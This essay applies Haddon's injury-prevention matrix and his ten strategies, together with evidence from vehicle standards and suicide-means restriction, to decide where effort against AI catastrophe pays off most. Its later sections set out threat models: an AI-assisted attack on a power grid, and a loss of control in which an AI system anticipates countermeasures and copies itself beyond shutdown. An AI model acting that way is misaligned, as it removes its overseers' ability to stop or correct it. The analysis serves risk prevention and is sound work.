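# Where in the causal chain effort to prevent AI catastrophe pays off most

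## How injury prevention divides a harm into phases and factors

Injury prevention is the branch of public health that tries to reduce how often and how badly people get hurt. Its practitioners sort protective measures by when they take effect (before, during or after the harmful event) and by what they act on (the person at risk, the thing that does the damage, or the surroundings). The table that combines these two lists is called the Haddon matrix, after William Haddon Jr., an American physician and engineer who was the first director of the federal highway safety agency and later president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

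Haddon built the table for road crashes. Others have since applied it to problems including pandemic influenza, in *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning*, and a radioactive "dirty bomb", in *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness and Response*. Catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause present a similar choice about where to intervene. Developers can work on how an AI system behaves at a critical moment. Governments and companies can limit, well beforehand, how much dangerous capability exists and what it can reach, and they can prepare to contain and repair damage. Money and skilled people are scarce, so it matters which of these efforts gets most of them.

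### From careless people to damaging energy

For most of history, people saw injuries as accidents, chance events that nobody could predict or prevent. *Injury and Injury Control*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two more beliefs that slowed scientific study: that some people are accident-prone, and that injury is punishment for an earlier moral offense. People usually blamed road crashes on the driver. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, describe a driver who fails to see a car coming from the right at an intersection. Most people will blame the driver for the crash, even if a building near the corner blocked the view or the driver's car had a narrow field of vision.

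Some parties stood to gain from that way of thinking. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon accused car manufacturers of having for many years stressed individual responsibility to avoid building better crash protection into their cars.

Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot who survived a serious crash in the First World War, changed how injury was understood. Other men had died in much milder impacts, and Haddon said in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, an address of the late 1960s, that this discrepancy troubled De Haven until he set out to explain it. In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Survival depended on more than speed at impact. It also depended on how much force a body can tolerate and on the conditions of the impact, above all what the body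 struck and how abruptly it stopped.

A body that moves at speed *v* and stops evenly over a distance *d* undergoes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 50 kilometers per hour (13.9 meters per second), a stop within 5 centimeters, say against a hard dashboard, means a deceleration of nearly 200 times gravity. If the same stop takes half a meter, the deceleration is only about 20 times gravity, although the initial speed and total energy are the same. People can survive that deceleration. Baker and Haddon cite the researcher John Stapp, who strapped himself in and went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average of about 21 times gravity.

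So everyone may still survive a crash if the car holds its occupants and slows them gently. Haddon called this "packaging", and Baker and Haddon compare it to mailing a vase, which survives rough handling in a good box but breaks if it falls out.

De Haven's results did not provide a general theory of what an injury is. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through populations, already explained infections in terms of a host who falls ill, an agent that causes the illness, and an environment in which the two meet. In 1949 John Gordon proposed treating injuries the same way. *From monocausality to systems thinking* recounts that he pointed to similar patterns of death in a typhoid outbreak among a circus troupe and in a nightclub fire. But Gordon mistook objects such as a glass-paneled door or a loose board for agents, and Haddon objected that neither is necessary for an injury. People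 also fall and break bones in houses with no loose boards, for example. An agent, in the strict sense, is the thing without which that particular kind of damage cannot occur.

In 1961, the psychologist James Gibson identified the missing agent as energy. He argued that a living body can be injured only through an exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached essentially the same view three months later. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, give the usual formulation, that damage results when energy reaches the body in quantities or at rates it cannot withstand. This definition needs adjusting for a few cases. Water in the lungs, carbon monoxide and cyanide do harm by interfering with the body's own use of energy, and frostbite comes from too little heat, which led Haddon to speak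 of "negative agents".

Haddon also separated the agent from whatever carries it. A mosquito carries the malaria parasite, a power line carries electricity, and a moving car carries mechanical energy. The distinction matters because many measures have to work on the carrier. Engineers can't abolish kinetic energy, but they can redesign a steering column that could otherwise impale the driver in a crash.

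### The Haddon matrix

Haddon's matrix has a row for each phase of a harmful event. The pre-event phase covers whatever affects the likelihood of harmful contact between host and agent. The event phase covers the contact itself, whose circumstances determine how much damage the host suffers. The post-event phase covers what happens to the damaged host afterwards. Baker and Haddon illustrate the phases with polio. Before the vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools and crowds, a pre-event measure that reduced contact with the virus. Vaccination works in the event phase because it stops the virus from paralyzing a child it reaches. The post-event phase includes saving the patient's life, limiting paralysis and providing rehabilitation.

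The columns hold the factors, which Haddon labeled "human", "vehicle" (or "vector") and "environment". Later users often write "host", "agent" and "environment". The table below fills in the nine cells for a car crash. Most of its entries come from the Iowa Department of Transportation's teaching sheet, *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, and a few come from Haddon's own examples.

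| Phase | Host (driver, passenger) | Agent and its carrier (mechanical energy, the vehicle) | Environment (the road and its surroundings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Sobriety, good eyesight, rest, driving experience | Sound brakes and tires, stability control, travel speed | Lighting, road markings, divided highways, layout of intersections |
| Event | Wearing a seat belt, securing children in child seats | Crush space, energy-absorbing steering column, doors that stay shut | Guard rails, median barriers, roadside poles that break away |
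| Post-event | Age and general health of the victim | Fuel tank that resists fire, automatic crash notification | Ambulance service, distance to a trauma hospital, rehabilitation programs |

A measure's row depends on when it protects someone, which may be long after it was installed. A steering column is fitted years before a crash, but it belongs to the event phase because it protects the driver when the chest strikes the wheel. The row also depends on which event the analyst has picked. In his address, Haddon put fuel tank standards in the post-crash phase because they prevent a fire after the collision. A few years later, he and Baker listed crash-resistant fuel systems among the crash-phase measures. A fire engineer would treat the fire as the event and count the same tank as pre-event protection. None of these classifications is a mistake, but people who have chosen different events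 will mean different things when they discuss how much "prevention" a society is doing.

Haddon noted in 1980 that users often split the environment into physical and sociocultural parts, which gives the matrix a fourth column and twelve cells. In Iowa DOT's version, the sociocultural column lists graduated licensing, public attitudes to drinking and laws against impaired driving in the pre-event row, seat belt and helmet laws in the event row, and funding for emergency medicine in the post-event row. The column makes room for measures that neither change an object nor train a driver, which an engineer might otherwise leave out.

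To use the matrix, an analyst records for each cell what a society already spends there, what research supports the measures, and what they cost for the harm they avert. This shows which cells have received little money or research. In his address, Haddon described the post-crash row of the 1960s as badly neglected. He quoted a survey of 133 American cities and towns which found that no agency controlled the establishment of ambulance services in 38 percent of them. About 76 percent of the replies reported no specific training in how to remove injured people from wrecks.

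The crash row had contained little for a different reason. Some people argued that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. A crash is unlikely on any one trip, but Haddon estimated in reply that at least one car in five would, at some time in its life, be in a crash that threw someone against its interior hard enough to injure them.

### The ten strategies and the tiger

The matrix shows where to look for measures but doesn't list them. Haddon developed a second scheme to do that, and he considered it more satisfactory in many respects. Its mature form, a list of ten strategies against damage from energy, appeared in 1970 in a short paper called "On the Escape of Tigers". By 1980 he had reworded the strategies to cover hazards of every kind, including toxins, oil spills and regimes that wage war.

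The tiger in the title is a hazard simple enough to illustrate every strategy on the list. Suppose a town is considering a zoo, and the event is a tiger attacking a person. The table below shortens Haddon's 1980 wording of the strategies, and its third column gives one of his own examples for each.

| Strategy | Applied to the tiger | Haddon's example | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Breed and import no tigers | Producing no plutonium | Pre-event |
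| 2. Reduce the amount of the hazard | Keep one tiger instead of ten | Less lead in paint | Pre-event |
| 3. Prevent the release of the hazard | Lock the cage | Bolting mine roofs | Pre-event |
| 4. Modify the rate or spread of its release | Fit gates that let out one animal at a time | Brakes, reactor control rods | Pre-event or event |
| 5. Separate hazard and host in time or space | Clear the streets when a tiger is loose | Evacuation | Pre-event |
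| 6. Put a material barrier between them | Give the keeper a shield | Surgeon's gloves | Pre-event or event |
| 7. Modify basic qualities of the hazard | Blunt the claws | Breakaway roadside poles | Event |
| 8. Make the host more resistant | Vaccinate keepers against tetanus | Earthquake-resistant buildings | Event |
| 9. Begin to counter damage already done | Drive off the tiger and stop the bleeding | Rescuing the shipwrecked | Post-event |
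| 10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate | Surgery and physical therapy | Rebuilding after a fire | Post-event |

The order roughly follows time, but its middle part doesn't match the three phases closely. Brakes slow the release of energy before a collision, while a seat belt spreads the same energy out during it. Barriers can also belong to either the pre-event or the event phase. In a matrix for an industrial machine, Haddon put the shielding of moving parts in the pre-event phase because the shield keeps the worker's hand from touching them. Baker and Haddon treat a guard rail as an event-phase measure because it takes effect after the car has left the road.

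Haddon wrote that the list was an aid to thinking and teaching, not a formula for what to do in a particular case. It helps in particular to keep people from overlooking an option because everyone takes the hazard for granted. Runyan and Baker value the list's first strategy because it makes people consider whether a dangerous product has to exist at all.

### Why the order of causes does not fix the order of measures

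Haddon argued that the first cause of an injury is not necessarily the best place to prevent it. Society wants fewer and milder injuries, and a measure serves that aim wherever in the sequence it takes effect. Suppose drinking leads to a swerve, the swerve to a collision and the collision to a crushed chest. Even if drinking came first or contributed most, campaigns against it may not save the most people, because the easiest link to break depends on the means available.

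Baker and Haddon apply this to the psychological and cultural factors behind many crashes. They write that such factors may be major causes, but it does not follow that psychological screening of drivers deserves priority. An airbag or a well-designed guard rail protects people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a suicidal one, a blown tire or an icy road, and nobody has to diagnose which it was. Haddon adds cases in which nobody knows the exact cause. Pasteurization makes milk safe without anyone identifying the germs in a given batch, and residents can leave the area around a burning chemical plant before anyone knows what is in the smoke.

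He granted that knowing the causes is often useful. His argument also depends on protection still being able to work at some point between the first error and the final damage, as it can in most car crashes. If the first contact destroys the host, ambulances and surgeons can't help. Robotham's *Hierarchy of Controls versus Haddon's 10 Countermeasures* gives a rule of thumb that safety practitioners use: the larger the energy relative to what the structures at risk can resist, the earlier in the list one must choose the strategy.

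### Passive and active measures

In the early 1960s, Haddon also distinguished passive measures from active ones, a distinction that applies to every phase and factor. A passive measure protects people even if they do nothing, while an active measure works only if they act, usually every time. Purifying a town's water supply is passive, and telling residents to boil their water is active. An airbag and a seat belt both protect occupants in the event phase, but the airbag inflates by itself, while the occupant has to fasten the belt. Haddon meant the two words as the ends of a scale, with many measures in between.

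He held that public health agencies had consistently found passive measures much more effective, and that proven ones deserved priority. Efforts to get drivers to wear seat belts in the early 1970s show why. Researchers tested a television campaign in a community with two cable systems, showing the messages on only one, and the viewers who saw them buckled up no more often than before. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 models had no substantial effect either, since most people found ways around them. Starter locks kept 1974 models from starting until the front-seat occupants had handled their belts in the right sequence, and about half the drivers of those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Even with the locks, belts provided only about half the protection they could have, assuming buckled and unbuckled drivers crash equally often.

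Passive protection still requires someone other than the person protected to act. A manufacturer has to install the airbag, and a government may have to compel the manufacturer to do so. Haddon wrote that by 1980 the three branches of the US government had fought for more than twelve years over whether to require passive crash protection in cars. He valued the distinction between active and passive protection partly because it forces people to ask who should do what. He did not dismiss measures aimed at individuals, and wanted to judge them, like any other measure, by how much they reduce the harm to society.

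### Terms from AI, and two meanings of "agent"

Applying this scheme to AI requires a few terms. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and it can fall well behind within a year. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as writing and running software or sending messages, without a person directing each step.

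Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and society intend. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very hard or impossible. A chatbot's rude answer is a failure of alignment but not a loss of control, because the operator can still switch the chatbot off.

Injury prevention and AI research use the word "agent" for nearly opposite things. Haddon's agent is whatever does the damage, typically energy, which has no aims. An AI agent is software that acts on its own toward a goal. The same system can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and disables them. But an AI agent that watches a network for intruders is a protective measure, and a model that only answers questions can add to a hazard without being an AI agent. It is clearest to use "agent" alone for Haddon's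 sense and "AI agent" for the software.

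## What the injury record shows about where prevention worked

Haddon wanted society to use whichever measures reduced harm most, wherever they fell in the chain of causes. Road safety and suicide prevention offer the best evidence on which measures those are. In both fields, some measures changed the conditions people faced, by redesigning cars or removing poisons, while others were meant to improve the decisions people make while driving or in a crisis. Researchers have counted the deaths under both approaches.

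### Vehicle standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), successor to the agency Haddon led, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for new cars and light trucks. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the technologies covered by these standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 64 percent of that total to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with the entire total.

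The agency can't count prevented deaths directly, so it estimates them. Kahane explains the method in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, with figures for 1960 to 2012. Analysts compare deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a model received a technology, and adjust for other differences. In frontal collisions between vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns cut drivers' deaths by 12.1 percent, lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, and airbags cut the deaths that still remained by 25.3 percent. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers who would have died in such collisions in cars of 1960 design, about 381 would still die with all three technologies (1,000 × 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747).

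The model then runs this calculation backwards. If the national register of fatal crashes lists 381 belted drivers killed in such collisions in modern cars, the model estimates that the three technologies saved another 619. The total over all crash types and years is 613,501 lives saved. The table below rounds Kahane's estimates and sorts them by Haddon's phases.

| Phase | Technologies | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
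|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Better brakes, electronic stability control, reflective tape on truck trailers | 2,000 | 27,200 |
| Event | Seat belts | 15,500 | 329,700 |
| Event | Airbags, steering columns, door locks, padding, child seats and others | 10,100 | 256,600 |
| Post-event | Fuel systems that resist fire after a rear impact (latest upgrade only) | 9 | 26 |

The event phase accounts for more than 95 percent of the lives saved over the whole period, but that does not make it the best phase for every road safety budget. The model leaves out safer roads, campaigns against drunk driving, ambulances and hospitals. Pre-event technology also arrived late. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, saved nearly 1,400 people in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. And carmakers had done so little about crash protection before the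 1960s that the first improvements were bound to produce large gains, which reflect that neglect as well as how well the measures work.

Seat belts, the largest item in the table, are an active measure. Laws increased their use far more than persuasion, which had little effect. As states began to require belt use, the estimated number of lives saved each year by all vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. Simons and colleagues report that belt use climbed from less than 15 percent in 1983 to over 80 percent by 2007. So governments can change what people do, at least when the act is simple and the law requires it. But a driver buckles up while the car is parked and nothing is wrong, and the belt then makes the driver's decision in the last second before a collision less important.

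The totals rest on strong assumptions. Kahane calls it a "leap of faith" to suppose that the unseen survivors exist, since nobody can say who they are. The model also holds everything else constant, including how people drive. Actual deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell only from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012. Most of the estimated benefit is the gap between the 2012 figure and the 49,214 deaths that the model predicts without the technologies. If deaths had risen that far, Kahane concedes, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of them. The agency is also evaluating its own rules. Even so, the estimates for individual technologies come from real crashes, and analysts who repeated the work for belts, frontal airbags and stability control on later vehicles got similar results.

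### Driver education

Studies of driver education have the better design, because researchers can assign people to a course at random. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) combined seven systematic reviews covering 83 programs and found that courses improved knowledge and driving performance but did not reduce crashes or injuries.

One of those reviews pooled 21 randomized trials of courses for people who already had a license. Trained drivers had 0.98 times as many crashes as untrained ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.01, so a benefit of more than about 4 percent is unlikely. Traffic offenses fell by 4 percent. In another review, of three randomized trials of school courses, the ratio for crashes was 1.03, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.08. School courses can do harm because teenagers who take them get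 their licenses earlier and so drive more at a dangerous age. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a separate overview, reports that programs in which parents supervise practice did not reduce crashes either.

In *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025), Walshe, Romer and colleagues are more hopeful about professional lessons on the road. They know of only one randomized trial of such lessons, the DeKalb study of 1983. Its investigators concluded that the lessons did not reduce crashes overall, but the most rigorous re-analysis found 13.1 percent fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing, when the risk is highest. The investigators did not record how much the participants drove. More recent data from Ohio and California, where young drivers must take lessons, also show lower crash rates, but without random assignment. Walshe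 and colleagues are now running a trial with about 1,000 teenagers in Pennsylvania and expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2027. They are measuring crash risk mainly by how often the new drivers brake hard, because the trial is too small to rely on crashes.

Vehicle design has still had a much larger effect than driver training. A seat belt cuts a driver's risk of death in a frontal collision by about two fifths, whereas training after licensing has little or no effect on the number of crashes. Walshe and colleagues cite estimates that driver error accounts for 76 to 94 percent of crashes, so the most common cause has been one of the hardest to change. This failure covers only one cell in the pre-event row of the matrix, educating the host. Graduated licensing also acts before the crash, by keeping new drivers out of the riskiest conditions until they have experience, and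 it has reduced deaths among young drivers.

### Do protected people take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to vehicle standards in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He reasoned that drivers accept some risk to get places faster, so they will drive faster or less carefully if crashes become less dangerous. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices, but Peltzman concluded that drivers' behavior had offset virtually all of that benefit. His figures over time suggested that occupant deaths fell while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal crashes rose, though his comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

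If a device cuts the chance of dying in a crash by a fraction *e*, and drivers respond by having a fraction *c* more crashes, occupant deaths are multiplied by (1 − *e*)(1 + *c*). The benefit disappears when *c* equals *e*/(1 − *e*). For a seat belt that prevents 42 percent of deaths, drivers would have to crash 72 percent more often to cancel the benefit. Pedestrian deaths are a more sensitive test of whether drivers respond this way, because any extra crashes endanger pedestrians and the belt doesn't protect them.

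Alma Cohen and Liran Einav applied that test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They tracked belt use and deaths across US states as the laws came in, and found that higher belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by considerably less than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Peltzman was therefore wrong that careless driving would completely offset the benefit of belts, but the official figures probably overstate that benefit.

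The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports NHTSA's finding that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths. Riskier driving or a change in the kinds of crashes people have could explain this. Drivers can notice improved braking every day and may come to rely on it, which is hard to do with a collapsible steering column.

### Restricting the means of suicide

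Suicide is a harder test of the same idea, because the person at risk intends the harm and might find another way. Until the 1960s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained lethal amounts of carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide and later replaced coal gas with natural gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

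That 40 percent is about 2,290 deaths, and total suicides fell by about 2,020. On the simplest reading, suicides by other methods rose by only about 270, so most of the people who would have died from gas did not die by suicide at all. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. But he also found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups, and saw signs of compensation in certain groups. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* therefore goes too far in stating that Britain saw no compensating increase.

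Other countries removed carbon monoxide from their gas and saw total suicides rise. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) has the largest collection of such cases, covering 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people between 1962 and 1973, yet the total rate rose from about 66 to 86. Suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million, two and a half times the fall in gas suicides, so people switching from gas could not explain the whole increase. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that an unrelated rise in other methods had hidden the benefit in the Netherlands and in Scotland.

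Lim and colleagues tested for substitution across 29 restrictions. If people always switched methods, a fall in one method would come with an equal rise in the others, giving a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. That rules out complete substitution as the general pattern, although these before-and-after comparisons do not adjust for trends already under way. Most of the studies had some risk of bias, and only four used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what followed.

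*Suicide epidemics* shows the same relationship in reverse, in periods when new methods of gassing spread. Among men in England and Wales, suicides by gassing rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935. Suicides by other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1, so the total rose by nearly a third.

In Sri Lanka, where pesticides were a common means of suicide, the government banned a series of the most toxic products from 1984 onward. According to figures Lim and colleagues collected, the national suicide rate fell from about 53 per 100,000 in 1995 to 23.5 in 2005. A later round of bans coincided more closely with a decline. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000 and total suicides by 4.0. These national trends have no control group, but the original researchers examined unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war, and judged them unlikely to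 explain the decline.

Partial restrictions had a mixed record. Banning pesticides reduced suicides more often than limiting sales to licensed users did. After Britain introduced a licensing rule for the weedkiller paraquat in 1972, paraquat suicides rose from 5–10 a year to 30 in 1977, but a similar rule for another pesticide in Finland preceded a large fall.

The main explanation for why removing a method of suicide works is that suicidal crises are usually brief. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that an obstacle may delay an attempt until the danger has passed, and that a person who does switch methods may use something less lethal. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* gives evidence for the effect of lethality from Western Samoa, where suicides rose when the pesticide paraquat arrived and fell after it was banned, but suicide attempts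 did not follow that pattern. If the attempt is the event, the ban worked mainly in the event phase, by making attempts less likely to be fatal while leaving people's decisions much as they were.

### Help at the moment of crisis

During the same years, the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, opened branches across Britain, and some people credited them with the fall in suicides. Kreitman judged that neither voluntary agencies nor better psychiatric services could have caused it. In 1968, Christopher Bagley compared towns and found better results in those with a Samaritans branch. But Jennings, Barraclough and Moss matched the towns more carefully in *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?* (1978) and found no significant difference.

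More structured help appears to work better. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,640 patients at US veterans' hospitals. Staff at some of the hospitals helped patients write a plan for coping with the next crisis and then phoned them. Over six months, 3.0 percent of these patients showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3 percent of those who received usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and most of the suicidal behavior they measured was nonfatal. The plans also include steps to put lethal means out of reach, so part of the help was changing the patient's surroundings in advance.

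The British gas case is the strongest evidence here that changing conditions can do more than help in a crisis. The change reached every household on the network, including people who would never have called for help. It was also unusually cheap as suicide prevention, because the country was changing its fuel anyway. If a government had to pay for such a change out of its health budget, the advantage over crisis services might be much smaller.

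### Care after the injury

Trauma care is the main post-event measure, and Haddon found it badly neglected. Baker and Haddon cite a study from a major American city where hospitals often failed to follow the most basic principles of treating the injured, even with patients who survived long enough to be fully treated. Hospitals later set up specialized trauma centers, with surgeons and equipment ready at all hours.

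In *A National Evaluation of the Effect of Trauma-Center Care on Mortality* (2006), MacKenzie and colleagues compared 18 hospitals that had a top-level trauma center with 51 that had none, in 14 states, using data on 5,191 patients with moderate to severe injuries. After adjustment for age, severity of injury and other differences, 10.4 percent of trauma center patients died within a year, compared with 13.8 percent of patients at the other hospitals, a reduction of about a quarter. The reduction was mostly among the most severely injured. Because ambulance crews and doctors decided where patients went, unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

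The study compares good care after an injury with ordinary care. It shows that a neglected cell had room for improvement, but not that money does more good there than in the event phase. It also doesn't show that the improvement was cheap, since a trauma center has to pay its staff while they wait for patients. A seat belt can save some of the people who would otherwise die at the roadside, before a hospital could help them, and it also reduces the number of patients the hospital has to treat.

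### What made this learning possible

Injury researchers could reach these conclusions because the harm is common. Chance alone makes a count of *N* independent deaths vary by about the square root of *N*. With 30,000 road deaths a year, that is about 170 deaths, or 0.6 percent, so researchers can detect even a small improvement. With 100 deaths, the variation is 10 percent. Lim and colleagues could not calculate the effect of a French ban on paraquat because the data for Marseille and the overseas territories contained only nine paraquat suicides before the ban and six after it.

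Somebody also has to record the deaths consistently. The United States has kept a national register of fatal crashes since 1975, and Kahane's estimates depend on it. Baker and Haddon describe an early system for other injuries, in which 119 emergency rooms reported every evening on the products that had hurt people that day. The government used the results to set safety standards. Without comparable records from before and after a change, people might have suspected Sri Lanka's decline but could not have measured it.

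The hazards in these cases do not plan. A concrete wall does not change in response to seat belts, which is one reason an estimate of the belts' effect made on one decade's cars still holds in the next. A suicidal person can look for another method, and in India hangings rose rapidly as pesticide suicides declined. But such a person usually acts in a short crisis rather than studying a safeguard for months to find its weak point. Success in preventing deaths from crashes and household gas is therefore weak evidence about a hazard that adapts.

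Finally, most people survived, and so did the society learning from the injuries. Researchers could study survivors to work out what had protected them, as De Haven did with falls. Governments also had time to correct their mistakes. American officials and safety campaigners tried television messages, buzzers and starter locks before state laws raised seat belt use in the 1980s. Tens of thousands of people died on the roads each year during that time, but the country could still count the deaths and try other measures. A catastrophe that destroyed the society, or its ability to respond, would leave nobody able to try again.

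## What the event, host, agent and environment are in an AI catastrophe

In a car crash, the event is plainly the collision and the hosts are the people in the car. For AI, an analyst has to choose the event and the host, and that choice determines which measures count as prevention and which cells of the matrix look neglected.

Three cases show the difficulties. Terrorists might use an AI model to attack a power grid. A capable AI system might escape its developer's control. Or people might slowly hand over decisions to AI systems, with no single event, until they have little influence left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this last case as a danger separate from any sudden takeover.

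Not every instance of these would be a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A blackout lasting months across a continent could cause that much harm, though one lasting an afternoon would cause far less.

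### Defining the notions for AI

The host can be a hospital patient, a company, a state or humanity as a whole, and the choice of host determines what counts as the environment. The power grid is part of the environment if the host is a patient on a ventilator, but it is the thing to protect if the host is the company that runs it.

The agent is harder to identify. In Haddon's strict sense, it is whatever a given kind of damage cannot occur without, which for most injuries is energy. AI has no single physical equivalent. Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard because the same skill can serve good or bad ends. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers.

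Treating the AI model as the agent works for loss of control but not for an attack on the grid. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that attackers have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI. Disabling a grid this way requires commands that operate the equipment against its owner's wishes, so those commands are the agent. The AI model belongs with the carriers, next to the malicious software it helps to write. Calling the model the agent would repeat Gordon's mistake about the loose board, and could lead a government to restrict AI models while leaving the grid open to attackers who don't use them.

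The table below applies the definitions to all three cases.

| | Grid attack | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Hostile commands cut off the power | An AI system begins to operate where nobody can stop it | None, only a shift over years |
| Host | The power company and its customers | The developer at first, then possibly everyone | People in general, as workers, voters and consumers |
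| Agent | Commands that operate equipment against its owner's wishes | The system's ability to act against people's interests | Institutions' shrinking need for people |
| Carrier | Malicious software and the model that helped write it | Copies of the model and the computers they run on | AI systems that do people's work |
| Environment | Computer networks, neighboring grids, law | Data centers, the internet, other AI systems, law | Markets, culture, the state |

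The agent in the last column is a "negative agent", an absence that causes harm, as a lack of heat causes frostbite. Employers and governments would no longer need people, and that need used to protect people.

### The grid attack in nine cells

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to find a way into a power company's control system and then cuts off electricity to a large city. Several of the entries below come from Bernardi and colleagues, who discuss such attacks, and the rest follow from Haddon's strategies.

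| Phase | Host (power company, customers) | Agent and its carrier (hostile commands, malicious software, AI model) | Environment (networks, neighboring grids, law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Repairing known software flaws, keeping control systems off the internet | Limiting who can use models with strong hacking skills | International agreements to prosecute attackers, warnings shared between companies |
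| Event | Backup power in hospitals, staff who can run equipment by hand | A cap on how much equipment one command can switch off | Neighboring grids that disconnect before the failure spreads |
| Post-event | Practiced plans for restarting the grid, spare transformers | Removing the malicious software, closing the accounts the attackers used | Compensation schemes, repair crews from other regions |

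Every cell has an entry, as it does for a car crash. AI appears only in the middle column, and the other six cells would look much the same if the attackers had written all their software themselves. AI could still change how useful the measures in those six cells are. If it lets more groups attempt such attacks, a hospital will need its generator more often, and if it lets them move faster, a power company will have less time to repair a flaw.

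Chin's pathway for cyberattacks has the same range of options. Developers can reduce what the models can do, potential victims can strengthen their defenses, and later in the pathway society can limit the damage from a successful attack.

### What changes when control is lost

Unlike malicious software, which usually follows its author's instructions, a capable AI system may anticipate a countermeasure and work around it. This makes the entries in the agent column less dependable. For example, cutting a data center's electricity would stop a system that is only malfunctioning there, but not one that has already copied itself elsewhere.

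The post-event row changes most. After a grid attack, technicians can remove the malicious software. The equivalent here is to find and stop every copy of the system, which must be hard if people have already lost control of it. The cell for the agent after the event is therefore almost empty by definition. Haddon used empty cells to find neglected measures, such as ambulance services in the 1960s. Here, a cell may be empty because no measure would work, in which case spending money on it would achieve nothing.

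In Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control, the entire row disappears because the consequence is human extinction, which leaves no host to treat. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, and the event is that it makes biological weapons and builds drones. Chin therefore places most measures upstream, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. But the pathway follows a fictional scenario, and Chin acknowledges that arguments for this danger seldom include the physical steps. The pathway is not evidence that every loss of control would cause extinction.

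In Chin's own historical comparison, the catastrophe was less complete. In 1973 the Chilean military overthrew the elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. The country and its people still existed, so there was a post-event phase, though it was long and terrible. The soldiers needed other people to run the country, which an AI system might not.

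### Gradual disempowerment has no event

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. A government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who can work, and an army needs soldiers willing to obey.

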